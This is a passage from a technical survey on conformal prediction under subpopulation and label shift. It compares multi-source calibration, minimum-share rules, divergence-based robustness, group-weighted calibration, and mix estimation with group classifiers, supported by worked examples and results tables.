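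3. Use s(x, y) = −h(x, y) as the score in every group.
4. Calibrate each group separately and apply max-p aggregation.

Because the score is shared, the last step amounts to using the largest threshold. Errors in the first two steps can enlarge the prediction sets but cannot invalidate the guarantee. If the estimated densities and weights converge to the true ones as the data grow, the sets approach the smallest possible size. For numerical answers, the set can consist of separate intervals, so the algorithm tests a grid of candidate values and joins the accepted ones.

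### How much smaller the sets become

Yang and Jin compared MDCP with the plain union in simulations with ten input variables and a 90% target. They used 37.5% of the data for training, 12.5% for calibration and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The table shows three of their settings for a problem with six classes. The last column gives the set size when the algorithm uses the true densities.

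| Groups | Labelled cases per group | Union: lowest group coverage | Union: classes per set | MDCP: lowest group coverage | MDCP: classes per set | Classes per set with true densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 each | 96.1% | 3.78 | 90.3% | 2.53 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 4,800, 600 and 600 | 97.0% | 4.32 | 90.2% | 3.74 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 600 each | 99.6% | 5.66 | 91.3% | 3.39 | 3.19 |

With ten groups, the plain union returned nearly all six classes, which makes it almost useless. MDCP's sets were 40% smaller. Its advantage shrank when one group supplied most of the data. The sets would have stayed small in that setting too if the true densities had been known, so the likely cause is that the models for the two small groups had only about 225 training cases each.

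Across 120 classification settings, MDCP's lowest group coverage stayed between 89.8% and 92.2%, while the union's ranged from 94.1% to 100%. MDCP's sets were 9% to 51% smaller than the union's, with a median reduction of 32%. In 120 regression settings, the median reduction was 26%. The reduction is smallest when the groups' answers or inputs hardly overlap, because a shared score then can't shrink the sets much. MDCP also takes longer to run because it has to learn the weights. With three equal groups, it took 53 seconds, compared with 7 for the union.

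The satellite experiment used 140,459 images from 2016, each showing one of 62 kinds of site, and treated six world regions as groups. A threshold from a data-rich region such as the Americas gave well under 90% coverage elsewhere. The plain union overshot the target, while MDCP came close to it in the worst region, with sets smaller than some of those calibrated for a single region. One region, labelled "Other", made up 0.05% of the training images. At that rate, its calibration set held fewer than 20 images, so few that the ordinary rank rule uses the highest score as the threshold. A few images from one region can therefore determine the prediction sets for every region.

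A second image dataset recorded the wealth of 2,664 urban and 4,871 rural places in Africa. Calibrating on only one of the two groups gave coverage as low as about 60% in the other. MDCP maintained the target coverage in both groups, with narrower intervals than the union.

The medical data came from the expenditure survey that Romano and colleagues used. Unlike their separate thresholds, MDCP needed race labels only in the calibration data, yet it brought coverage of the worse-covered group close to 90%. Its intervals were even shorter than those calibrated for one group alone, but this comparison somewhat overstates MDCP's advantage because the single-group intervals used a score poorly suited to the skewed outcomes.

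### Choosing one group instead of the union

A union includes prediction sets from groups that the test case almost certainly does not belong to. In *Multi-source conformal prediction*, Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026) propose using only one group's set for each test case. Their method adds random noise to the test input and selects the group with the highest density of training inputs around the resulting point. It then computes a threshold from that group's calibration cases, giving more weight to those near the noisy point.

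The method assumes that the relation between input and answer is the same in every group. If it is, choosing the wrong group does little harm, and the test population need not be a mixture of the groups, as long as its inputs fall where some group has data. The coverage guarantee is approximate, falling short of 1 − α by an amount that grows with the noise and with the chance that a test input falls where every group has little data.

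In a simulation with ten groups, unions had coverage close to 100%, while the selection method stayed near its 90% target with much shorter intervals. On the satellite images, Hore and colleagues obtained 88.6% coverage with a median of about seven classes per set. On the medical survey, coverage was 88.1% to 88.3% for white patients and 90.1% to 90.8% for non-white patients, depending on the survey panel. Coverage remained stable as the share of white patients in the test population varied from 0% to 100%.

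The assumption fails in the running example if A and B have the same inputs, because the two groups have different errors for the same input. The density of inputs then contains no information about the group. If the method selects A for a case from B, it applies a threshold of about 0.9, which covers only 45% of B.

### No group labels, but a minimum share

All of these methods need group labels in the calibration set. Yang and Jin leave open whether their approach could work with pooled, unlabeled data. A cruder method works without labels if each group makes up at least a share δ of the calibration population. It runs ordinary conformal prediction on the pooled data with an error rate of αδ instead of α.

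This is enough because group k's misses are only a part of all the misses in the calibration population:

P(miss) ≥ π_k × P(miss | group k)

Ordinary conformal prediction keeps the left side at or below αδ, and π_k is at least δ. Dividing by π_k gives

P(miss | group k) ≤ αδ/π_k ≤ αδ/δ = α

Each group therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α, and so does every mix of the groups. The argument does not depend on what the groups are or how many there are, but it requires independent draws for calibration, so that knowing the test case's group reveals nothing about the calibration scores.

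In the running example, B's share is 10%, so δ = 0.1 and the error rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The pooled threshold must cover 99% of the calibration population:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × q/2 = 0.99

This gives q = 1.8, the same threshold that B's own labelled cases would give. The calibration set needs at least 1/0.01 − 1 = 99 cases.

The match is exact because A has no scores above 1, so all the misses fall in B, which is the worst case the rule allows for. If both groups had scores uniform between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.9 would cover 90% of each, but the rule would still give 0.99.

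How much the prediction sets widen also depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The next table shows how much regression intervals widen at a 90% target, relative to ordinary pooled calibration, for normal errors and for Laplace errors, which have heavier tails.

| Minimum share δ | Pooled coverage required | Fewest calibration cases | Widening, normal errors | Widening, Laplace errors |
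|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 19 | 1.19 times | 1.30 times |
| 20% | 98% | 49 | 1.41 times | 1.70 times |
| 10% | 99% | 99 | 1.57 times | 2.00 times |
| 5% | 99.5% | 199 | 1.71 times | 2.30 times |
| 1% | 99.9% | 999 | 2.00 times | 3.00 times |

Pooling does not add information about a small group. With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, the realised pooled coverage varies around 99% with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. If all the misses fall in a group with a 10% share, that group's coverage varies ten times as much, or about three points. A threshold based on the group's own 100 cases would give roughly the same variation.

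The value of δ has to come from outside the data. For example, a hospital network might know that each site supplies at least 5% of the records. Overestimating δ weakens the guarantee in proportion. If a user sets δ = 0.1 but one group has only a 5% share, the prediction sets could miss on up to 20% of that group's cases.

If we know a limit on how much the mix can change, we can use a smaller threshold. When no group's share can grow by more than a factor R, an error rate of α/R is enough, because each group's contribution to the misses also grows by at most R. For example, if B's share may rise from 10% to at most 50%, then R = 5 and the pooled threshold must cover 98% of the calibration population, which gives q = 1.6. This is the same threshold as for a known 50/50 mix, and it needs only 49 calibration cases.

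### Why little better is possible without labels

The αδ rule looks wasteful, and Barber and colleagues asked whether a better method could replace it. They required coverage of at least 1 − α within every region of inputs with probability at least δ, whatever the distribution of the data. In their medical example, a 95% target for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients would require giving everyone 99.5% intervals under the αδ rule.

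They also considered a randomised version of the rule. It calibrates at an even lower error rate, cαδ with c between 0 and 1, and then returns the empty set at random just often enough to bring the guaranteed coverage back down to 1 − α. They proved that, for continuous inputs, any method with the required guarantee does essentially no better in expected length than these simple constructions.

This is because no method can use a finite sample with no repeated inputs to distinguish random noise from a fixed but very irregular relation between input and answer. If the relation is fixed, the inputs at which the prediction sets miss the answer form a region. Adding other inputs until the region has probability δ produces a subgroup that contains every miss. The subgroup's miss rate is the overall rate divided by δ, so the overall rate must be at most αδ to keep the subgroup's rate at or below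 α.

Any such region could be one of the hidden groups. Hidden groups can also overlap in their inputs, so protecting all of them is at least as hard as protecting all such regions. The theorem does not rule out better methods for a restricted collection of groups. Barber and colleagues also found that, for regions of similar patients, the achievable interval length depends on how complex the collection of regions is. Group labels help for the same reason, because they replace all conceivable subgroups with a short list.

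### Protection within a given distance

If even the minimum share is unknown, a user can instead limit how far the whole test distribution may move. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, construct prediction sets that are valid for every distribution within a chosen distance ρ of the calibration distribution. They measure distance by an f-divergence, a family of measures based on how much more or less common each outcome becomes. One member is the chi-square divergence, which for two mixes of the same groups is at most

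½[π₁(λ₁/π₁ − 1)² + … + π_K(λ_K/π_K − 1)²]

Suppose a threshold covers a share β of the calibration population. Only two outcomes matter, covered and missed, so the question is how far the covered share can fall. If it falls to z, the chi-square divergence is at least (β − z)²/(2β(1 − β)). Setting this equal to ρ and solving for z gives the lowest possible coverage:

lowest coverage = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

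or zero if this expression is negative. The user picks the smallest β that makes the lowest coverage 1 − α, and takes the pooled threshold at that level. The required β depends only on α, ρ and the choice of divergence, so the method is ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target. The αδ rule has the same form, with distance measured by the largest factor by which any outcome becomes more common.

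In the running example, the distance needed to include a given share of B follows from the formula for mixes. The last column gives the threshold that is enough if only the mix can change.

| Highest share of B to include | Distance ρ | Pooled coverage required | Threshold for that distance | Threshold for that mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.056 | 96.3% | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.889 | 99.5% | 1.90 | 1.60 |
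| 100% | 4.5 | 99.9% | 1.98 | 1.80 |

Protecting against mixes up to 50/50 this way requires a threshold of 1.90, higher than the 1.8 that covers every mix. The threshold is higher because the same distance also includes populations that no mix of A and B could produce, such as one with unusually many of B's worst cases. If the groups are stable and their labels are available, the largest group threshold is the better choice. If the distributions inside the groups may also change, the distance-based set offers some protection, while the largest group threshold guarantees nothing.

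With n calibration cases, using the plain quantile at the required level can leave coverage short by an amount proportional to 1/n. Cauchois and colleagues give a small correction that removes the shortfall. In the example, the correction requires about 200 calibration cases for the 50% row and more than 900 for the last row.

Underestimating the distance weakens the guarantee gradually. If a user prepares for a 20% share of B and the share turns out to be 50%, coverage is still guaranteed to be at least about 71%. The actual coverage at a threshold of 1.26 would be 81.5%.

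### Choosing the distance

No calibration set can reveal how far a future population will move. Cauchois and colleagues therefore assume that the future will differ from the present by about as much as parts of the present data differ from the whole. They motivate this with a population made up of several subpopulations. Without labels, they search for poorly covered parts of the input space:

1. Choose the smallest share δ of cases that counts as a part.
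2. Draw many random directions in the input space, each a weighted combination of the input variables.
3. Along each direction, find the range of values that contains at least a share δ of the cases and has the lowest coverage.
4. Raise the threshold until even this worst range reaches 1 − α for most of the directions, such as 95% of them.
5. Report the distance ρ that corresponds to the threshold.

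If no two scores are equal, the last step leaves the prediction sets unchanged. The distance then measures how much general protection the threshold provides. Requiring coverage in every direction would be stricter, but finding the worst range over all directions is usually infeasible when there are many input variables.

A faster version looks for a single bad direction. It fits a linear regression of the score on the inputs, using half of the calibration data, to find a direction in which errors tend to grow. It then uses the other half to set a threshold that covers the worst range along that direction. This method finds the worst direction under strong conditions, such as when the inputs are normally distributed and the noise increases steadily along one line, but is otherwise a heuristic.

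For the random search, the guarantee becomes more accurate as the calibration set grows. Its error is roughly proportional to 1/√(δn), so small parts need much more data. The guarantee covers only the kind of region searched, and only along most directions. Both searches can miss groups that the inputs do not reveal. If A and B have the same inputs in the running example, every range along every direction contains 90% A and 10% B, and the pooled threshold of 0.947 already covers 90% of each range. Apart from sampling noise, the search would return a distance of zero, and coverage in a 50/50 population would still be 71.1%.

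## Estimating the new mix from a batch of unlabelled test cases

A threshold that is valid for every mix is higher than most mixes require. If many test inputs have already arrived, a user can estimate their mix of groups and set the threshold for that mix alone. For a 50/50 population in the running example, this lowers the threshold from 1.8 to 1.6. Only the calibration cases need group labels. But coverage then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

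Reweighting the calibration scores to a known mix is well understood and loses little coverage. Estimating the mix is harder, and a popular method is biased.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to calibrate on one population for use in another. Each calibration case counts in proportion to its likelihood ratio w, which is how many times more common such a case is in the test population than in the calibration population. Under covariate shift, w depends only on the input:

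w(x) = p_test(x) / p_cal(x)

For a test input x, calibration case i gets the weight

w(x_i) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_n) + w(x))

The remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to a score of infinity that stands in for the test case's unknown score. The threshold is the smallest score for which the weights of all scores no larger than it add up to at least 1 − α. If every w is equal, each weight is 1/(n+1) and the rule is ordinary conformal prediction.

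The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose we know the n+1 cases but not which one is the test case. Each would be equally likely to be the test case without a shift, but with a shift the probability is proportional to w, so it equals the weight above. The test score is therefore at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Coverage has no matching upper limit, because a single case with a large weight can make the threshold jump.

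Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, since a constant factor cancels. A user can therefore estimate them by training a classifier to tell test inputs from calibration inputs. If p̂(x) is the classifier's estimated probability that x is a test input, then p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)) is proportional to w(x).

Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases from the original population, but only 82.2% after they resampled the test inputs to create a shift. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. When there was no shift to correct, estimated weights did almost no harm.

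Coverage varied more between repetitions with weights than without, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size:

n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²)

In the running example with a 50/50 test population, the weight w is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. With these weights, 1,000 calibration cases have an effective sample size of about 360.

Weights that depend only on the input can be wrong when the mix of groups changes, for example when two groups have the same inputs. But if the calibration cases have group labels, the weights can depend on the group. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of hospital A, which has its patients' inputs, answers and a sensitive attribute such as sex. Hospital B wants prediction intervals for its own patients but, for privacy, sends A only their inputs and the overall share of each sex. If patients of the same sex are alike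 at both hospitals, a patient's weight is the share of that patient's sex at B divided by its share at A. However, the formula also includes the test patient's own weight, which depends on that patient's sex, and B withheld it.

### Weighting by group

The group-weighted method of Bhattacharyya and Barber drops the test case's weight. Let F̂_k(q) be the share of group k's calibration scores at or below q. The threshold is the smallest q for which

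λ₁F̂₁(q) + … + λ_K F̂_K(q) ≥ 1 − α

This is the coverage formula for the new mix, with measured group coverages in place of the true ones. Each of the n_k calibration cases in group k has weight λ_k/n_k. The formula doesn't depend on any particular test case, so every test case gets the same threshold and none needs a group label.

Removing the infinite score costs a little coverage. For any distributions within the groups,

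coverage ≥ 1 − α − max_k λ_k/n_k

where the maximum covers the groups that occur in the calibration set. The loss is at most the largest weight that any one calibration case carries. With 900 cases from A, 100 from B and a 50/50 test population, it is 0.5/100, so coverage is at least 89.5%. The proof swaps the test case with calibration cases from its own group.

1. A test case comes from group k with probability λ_k. It is then exchangeable with the group's calibration cases, so swapping it with any of them leaves the probability of coverage unchanged.
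2. The swap replaces one score, with weight λ_k/n_k, in the weighted list. The new threshold is therefore at least as high as the original list's quantile at level 1 − α − λ_k/n_k.
3. After the swap, the case to be covered is one from the original calibration set. Averaged over all calibration cases with their weights, the covered share is at least 1 − α − max_k λ_k/n_k, by the definition of a quantile.

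The loss term cannot be made much smaller in general. Suppose five groups have equal shares, the target is 80%, and one group has a single calibration case. If that group's scores lie exactly where the threshold falls, coverage is 70%, however many cases the other groups have. In typical problems, however, Bhattacharyya and Barber expect the average group size to matter more than the smallest group's size.

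They also give a corrected version with no loss, which lowers the error rate to α − λ_k/n_k for test cases from group k. This requires knowing the test case's group. If the group is unknown, a user can apply the largest correction to every test case. In the example, this lowers the error rate from 10% to 9.5% and raises the threshold from 1.60 to 1.62.

Group weighting also works when groups are too small to have separate thresholds. With 100 equally common groups and five calibration cases in each, every separate threshold at the 90% level would be infinite. The group-weighted threshold can lose at most 0.01/5, or 0.2 percentage points, of coverage. But it guarantees coverage only on average over the stated mix, not within each group.

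### What wrong weights cost

Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès proved in 2021 how much coverage weighted conformal prediction can lose when the weights ŵ are wrong. If both the true and the estimated weights average 1 over the calibration population, and the estimate does not use the calibration set,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|

For groups with known calibration shares, the loss term becomes half the sum of the errors in the estimated shares:

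½(|λ̂₁ − λ₁| + … + |λ̂_K − λ_K|)

With two groups, this is just the error in B's share. If a user estimates 30% when the truth is 50%, the bound allows a loss of 20 points. With large samples, the actual loss is the same kind of product as for an uncorrected shift:

loss = (λ_B − λ̂_B) × (F_A(q) − F_B(q))

The threshold for a 30% share is 1.33, which covers all of A and two thirds of B. The loss is therefore 0.2 × 1/3, or 6.7 points.

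The bound is even looser when the calibration shares π also have to be estimated. Bhattacharyya and Barber calculate that, for K equally common groups, its loss term shrinks only like √(K/n). If the number of groups grows in proportion to the data, this term does not shrink to zero, whereas the loss term in their own bound does.

The proof relies on group counts from the calibration set itself. If a group is overrepresented there by chance, each of its cases gets a smaller weight, which cancels the overrepresentation. Counts from another sample don't correct for this. In simulations with five groups and 100 calibration cases, weights from a separate sample of 100 tended to give too little coverage, while weights from the calibration counts did not.

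A user can also estimate the test shares from a sample, by observing the groups of m randomly chosen test cases and using their proportions as λ. The extra loss is then at most 1/(m+1), or 0.5 points for m = 200. This is much smaller than the standard error of 3.5 points for a share of 50% estimated from 200 cases, because estimates that are too high and too low largely offset each other over many samples. In the running example, the error in any one sample moves coverage by about 0.7 points.

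This result applies to observed group labels, not to a classifier's guesses. When a case's group is easier to determine than its answer, the simplest solution may be to record the groups of a few hundred test cases.

### Groups missing from the calibration set

If a group has no calibration cases, group weighting treats all its scores as infinite. Let u be the total share of such groups in the test population. The threshold must cover a share (1 − α)/(1 − u) of test cases from the remaining groups. With a 90% target (α = 10%) and u = 5%, that share is 94.7%. If u exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer.

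Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that no other method can avoid this for numerical answers. If every case from the missing groups had the same number y as its answer, the calibration data would look the same, so the method would produce the same prediction sets. Cases with the answer y would make up at least a share u of the test population, and the method may miss at most a share α of all cases, so it must include y with probability at least u − α. This holds for every number y, so the expected length of the set is infinite.

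A user who doesn't know about the missing groups would spread the weights over the groups present. Coverage can then fall to about (1 − α)(1 − u), which is 85.5% for α = 10% and u = 5%. More calibration data from the known groups cannot prevent this.

### Averaging a group classifier's outputs

Often nobody can observe the group of any test case, so the mix has to be estimated from the inputs. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses a group classifier, a model that takes an input and returns a probability for each group. Its Algorithm 2 has four steps.

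1. Train the group classifier on cases with known groups.
2. Run it on every input in the test batch, and average its outputs to get an estimated mix λ̂.
3. Let m_k(q) be the number of calibration cases in group k that score at or below q. Find the smallest q for which λ̂₁m₁(q)/(n₁+1) + … + λ̂_K m_K(q)/(n_K+1) is at least 1 − α.
4. Use this q as the threshold for every test case.

Dividing by n_k + 1 instead of n_k amounts to adding an infinite score to every group's list. If λ̂ is the true mix, this removes the loss term without any test labels, but it makes coverage too high when groups are small. With 75 calibration cases per group and a 90% target, the threshold must cover 0.9 × 76/75 = 91.2% of the weighted calibration scores. This matches the average coverage that Wang and colleagues observed on ImageNet photographs with groups of about that size. With five cases per group, the threshold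 is infinite, while Bhattacharyya and Barber's version keeps it finite.

The coverage theorem for Algorithm 2 assumes that the classifier is multiaccurate. This means that, in every population of a stated family, its average output equals the true average group probabilities. For a population with mix λ, the condition is

average of c_k(X) = λ_k for every group k

where c_k(X) is the probability that the classifier gives to group k. Wang and colleagues take the family to be all possible test populations, and prove coverage of at least 1 − α in each of them. Their proof treats the batch average as if it were the average over the whole population, so it makes no allowance for a small batch.

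### Why exact multiaccuracy requires a perfect classifier

The family of all test populations includes one that consists only of group B. In that population, the classifier's probability for B must average 1, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, it must equal 1 on practically every input from B. The same holds for every other group. A classifier that meets the assumption exactly therefore always gives the correct group probability 1, which is possible only if no input can come from two groups.

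A much smaller family has the same consequence. Let a be the classifier's average probability for B on inputs from A, and b the average on inputs from B. In a population with share λ_B,

average output for B = a + (b − a)λ_B

If this equals λ_B at two different mixes, then a = 0 and b = 1. An imperfect classifier can therefore be multiaccurate for at most one mix of two groups.

Better training cannot remove the problem when groups overlap, because the correct group probabilities depend on the mix. If a classifier gives the correct group probabilities for every input in a 90/10 population, it will give wrong ones in a 50/50 population for inputs that both groups produce.

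Wang and colleagues consider the assumption easy to satisfy, citing a 2024 study by Dutch Hansen and colleagues which found that well-trained models tend to be close to multicalibrated without further adjustment. Multicalibration is stronger than multiaccuracy because it requires the averages to be correct even among inputs that receive the same output. But in the definitions that Wang and colleagues use, the populations are subsets of the inputs, and each input has a fixed true group probability. When groups overlap, a new mix changes that probability, so good performance on subsets of the old population is weak evidence of good performance on the new one.

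The assumption is a reasonable approximation if the inputs nearly reveal the group. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.97, the classifier's average for a 50/50 batch is 49%, and coverage in the running example is 89.8%.

### A worked failure

Now suppose that the inputs of A and B overlap more, so that the classifier gives B an average probability of 0.05 on inputs from A and 0.55 on inputs from B. In the calibration mix, its average output for B is

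0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10

which is correct. These averages are consistent with a classifier whose every probability is right in the calibration population. In a 50/50 batch, however, the average is

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.30

Algorithm 2 would then set the threshold for a population with 30% B. With large samples, it solves

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × q/2 = 0.9

and gets q = 1.33. True coverage is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 83.3%. The next table repeats the calculation for other mixes.

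| True share of B | Average output for B | Threshold from Algorithm 2 | Coverage | Coverage with the old threshold, 0.947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.92 | 92.3% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.95 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 15% | 0.97 | 87.6% | 85.3% |
| 50% | 30% | 1.33 | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| 100% | 55% | 1.64 | 81.8% | 47.4% |

The estimated share moves by only half as much as the true share, because b − a = 0.5. Algorithm 2 is much better than no correction when B becomes common, but it falls short of the target whenever the harder group grows. A larger batch would not help, because these figures are already for an unlimited one.

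### Correcting the estimate

The bias is easy to remove because the labelled calibration cases reveal a and b. Solving the formula for the average output gives

λ_B = (average output − a) / (b − a)

In the example, (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.55 − 0.05) = 0.5, which is the true share. The threshold is then 1.6, and coverage is 90%.

With K groups, let M be the table of average outputs, where the entry M_jk is the average probability for group j on inputs from group k. Let μ be the list of average outputs in the test batch. Then

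μ = Mλ, so λ = M⁻¹μ

Podkopaev and Ramdas use an equivalent calculation for label shift, called black box shift estimation, which Zachary Lipton and colleagues introduced in 2018. It estimates the new shares of the answers from the errors of a model that predicts those answers. The same algebra works for groups because the distribution of inputs within each category stays the same in both settings. One version averages the classifier's probabilities, and another counts how often the classifier ranks each category first.

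The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, since M measures its errors. Three conditions have to hold instead.

- Every group in the test population occurs in the calibration set.
- M has full rank, meaning that no group's average outputs are a weighted combination of the other groups' averages. With two groups, this only requires that a and b differ.
- The inputs within each group have the same distribution as before.

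If A and B have identical inputs, then a = b and the formula divides by zero. No other method can recover the mix from the inputs either, because the batch looks the same whatever the mix is. The largest group threshold and the αδ rule still work in that case.

Violations of the other conditions can go unnoticed. Suppose B's inputs drift and the classifier's average on them falls from 0.55 to 0.40. A 50/50 batch then has an average of 0.225, the formula puts B's share at 35%, and coverage is 85.7% even if the scores within each group have not changed. Similarly, if an unseen group C had an average of 0.30, a batch of only C would look like an even mix of A and B. The classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 over the groups it knows, so its average can never be used to detect a new one.

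The distribution of the classifier's outputs contains more information than their average. If the conditions hold, the histogram of outputs in the test batch should match the two groups' calibration histograms, combined in the estimated proportions. A clear mismatch means that the groups themselves have changed or that a new one has appeared. A match is weaker evidence, because the answers could still have changed.

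The choice of cases used to compute M also matters. A classifier is usually more accurate on its training cases than on new ones, so computing M from the training cases exaggerates the difference between groups. The correction is then too small, and some of the original bias remains.

### How the error grows when groups overlap

The formula divides by b − a, so sampling error in the averages has a larger effect on the estimated share when the groups are harder to tell apart. The next table gives the errors for a batch of 1,000 cases from a 50/50 population, with 900 calibration cases from A and 100 from B. To keep the arithmetic simple, the classifier's output is a yes or no for whether a case belongs to B. The last column shows the coverage if the estimated share is one standard error too low or too high, ignoring sampling error in the threshold.

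| A cases classed as B | B cases classed as B | Difference, b − a | Standard error of B's estimated share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.9 | 2.2 points | 89.5% to 90.4% |
| 25% | 75% | 0.5 | 5.6 points | 88.8% to 91.0% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.2 | 15 points | 85.7% to 92.3% |
| 45% | 55% | 0.1 | 31 points | 74.7% to 93.8% |

A larger batch removes only part of this error, because a and b also come from limited data. In the second row, an unlimited batch would reduce the standard error only from 5.6 to 4.6 points. Most of the remaining error comes from having only 100 labelled cases from B.

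Underestimating the share of the harder group lowers coverage by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. A user can therefore set the threshold for a high but plausible share of B instead of the best estimate. In the second row, the one-sided 95% upper limit is typically about 59%, which gives a threshold of 1.66 instead of 1.60. The intervals become 4% wider, and coverage stays at or above the target unless the true share exceeds the limit. With more than two groups, the user can set the threshold to the highest value that any plausible mix would need.

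When the groups overlap strongly, the formula can also return a share below 0% or above 100%. Maximum likelihood avoids this by choosing the mix that makes the individual outputs most likely. It requires a classifier whose probabilities are correct in the calibration population, and proceeds as follows.

1. Start with the calibration mix π as the current estimate λ̂.
2. For each test input, multiply the classifier's probability for each group by λ̂_k/π_k, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
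3. Average the adjusted probabilities over the batch to get a new λ̂.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimate stops changing.

In the first round, every ratio λ̂_k/π_k is 1, so the result is the plain average that Algorithm 2 uses, which is 30% in the worked example. With a large batch, further rounds bring the estimate to 50%. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that maximum likelihood tends to perform better in practice than inverting the classifier's errors. However, its theory requires the classifier's probabilities to be correct for all categories jointly, which is hard to guarantee.

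### Evidence from real data

Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that with weights estimated in this way, coverage reaches 1 − α only as the amount of data used to estimate the weights goes to infinity. They tested the inversion on white wine data with three quality classes, changing the class shares from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. With about 100 calibration cases, the true weights gave coverage close to the target. Estimated weights did slightly worse, but clearly better than no correction.

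Lee, Jadamba and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift*. They used a dataset of 9,982 chemical compounds to predict solubility in water, and resampled the test compounds to change the distribution of solubility. To estimate the shift, they divided the solubility scale into bins and treated each bin as a category. They compared plain inversion, a regularised version that limits extreme weights, and maximum likelihood. The table gives average coverage over 1,000 repetitions with a 90% target, and then average interval length on a logarithmic scale.

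| Bins | Inversion | Regularised inversion | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.5%, length 4.35 | 88.6%, length 4.80 | 89.9%, length 5.16 |
| 15 | 84.5%, length 3.99 | 87.7%, length 4.58 | 89.5%, length 5.03 |
| 50 | 80.4%, length 3.41 | 85.9%, length 4.20 | 89.2%, length 4.95 |
| 100 | 78.2%, length 3.17 | 84.3%, length 3.93 | 85.8%, length 4.19 |

All three estimators did worse with more bins, as the error analysis predicts, because narrow neighbouring bins are hard to tell apart and each contains few compounds. About 2,000 compounds were available for estimating the weights, so 100 bins held an average of 20 each. As the number of bins grew, average coverage fell and the standard deviation of coverage stayed between 3.1 and 3.4 points, which does not support Lee and colleagues' argument that more bins make coverage more stable.

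Solubility also shifted within each bin, so the bins are not strictly groups. Wider bins hide more of that shift, yet the results were best with only five bins. Where the population can be divided more or less finely, this result favours a few clearly different groups over many similar ones.

Knowing the new shares is not enough if the inputs within the groups have changed too. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Lee, Jung and Hong, 2026) studies this problem in a US health survey that does not measure every outcome each time, using earlier surveys to predict people's current cholesterol. The survey deliberately oversamples minorities, and the population changes between surveys, both in its demographic make-up and within each group.

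The method therefore weights each person by the product of two ratios. The first is their subgroup's current share divided by its share in the old data, as in group weighting. The second compares how common the person's other characteristics, such as continuous health measurements, are within that subgroup now and in the old data. In simulations, this kept coverage close to the target, while weighting by group alone could put coverage well below or above it. The second ratio is harder to estimate than a short list of shares, and the guaranteed coverage approaches the target more slowly as the number of continuous characteristics grows. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both surveys, so it does not handle groups that nobody recorded.

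## Inferring the group of each test case with a classifier

A single threshold for a whole batch makes no use of the information each input contains about its group. In the running example with a 50/50 mix, separate group thresholds would reduce the average width from 3.2 to 2.7. When test cases have no group labels, a classifier can guess each one's group, and the effect of a wrong guess depends on how the method uses the guesses.

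Per-group thresholds matter far more than this for some models. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studied photographs of landbirds and waterbirds in which waterbirds nearly always appear over water. Its groups combine species and background, and waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the calibration set. In one setting, a shared threshold with a 90% target covered 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Switching to per-group thresholds without changing the model raised coverage of the worst group by up to 34.5 percentage points.

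Training methods designed to help the worst group were no substitute for per-group thresholds. Coverage of that group varied by up to 35.8 points between training methods with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with per-group thresholds. The procedure tries every candidate species, so a user needs to know only the background. Octadion and colleagues note that a model with this bias encodes the background strongly in its internal features, so a classifier may be able to infer the background from them.

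### Using the likeliest group's threshold

The naive method has three steps.

1. Compute a threshold for each group from its own calibration cases.
2. Run the group classifier on the test input and pick the group with the highest probability.
3. Apply that group's threshold.

Let γ be the classifier's accuracy, the share of test cases that it assigns to the right group. A miss can happen in two ways. The classifier may pick the wrong group, which has probability 1 − γ. Or it may pick the right group while the score exceeds that group's threshold, which has probability at most α. Therefore

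coverage ≥ 1 − (1 − γ) − α = γ − α

With a 90% target, a classifier that is 95% accurate guarantees only 85% coverage, and one that is 75% accurate guarantees 65%. Wang and colleagues prove that coverage can fall this low, or to zero if the accuracy γ is below the target miss rate α. For example, suppose the thresholds are 1 for group A and 2 for group B, and the test population contains only B. Of its cases, 90% score 2 and 10% score 4. If the classifier assigns a fifth of all cases to A, all with a score of 2, those cases are missed along with the 10% that score 4, so coverage is 80% − 10% = 70%.

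The loss of coverage is usually smaller. When the groups share a score, only mistakes that give a case a lower threshold than its own group's can reduce coverage. The table shows the running example, assuming that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the score.

| Classifier's error rate in each group | Floor, γ − α | Coverage in a 50/50 mix | Coverage if all cases are from B |
|---|---|---|---|
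| 5% | 85% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| 25% | 65% | 85.6% | 78.8% |
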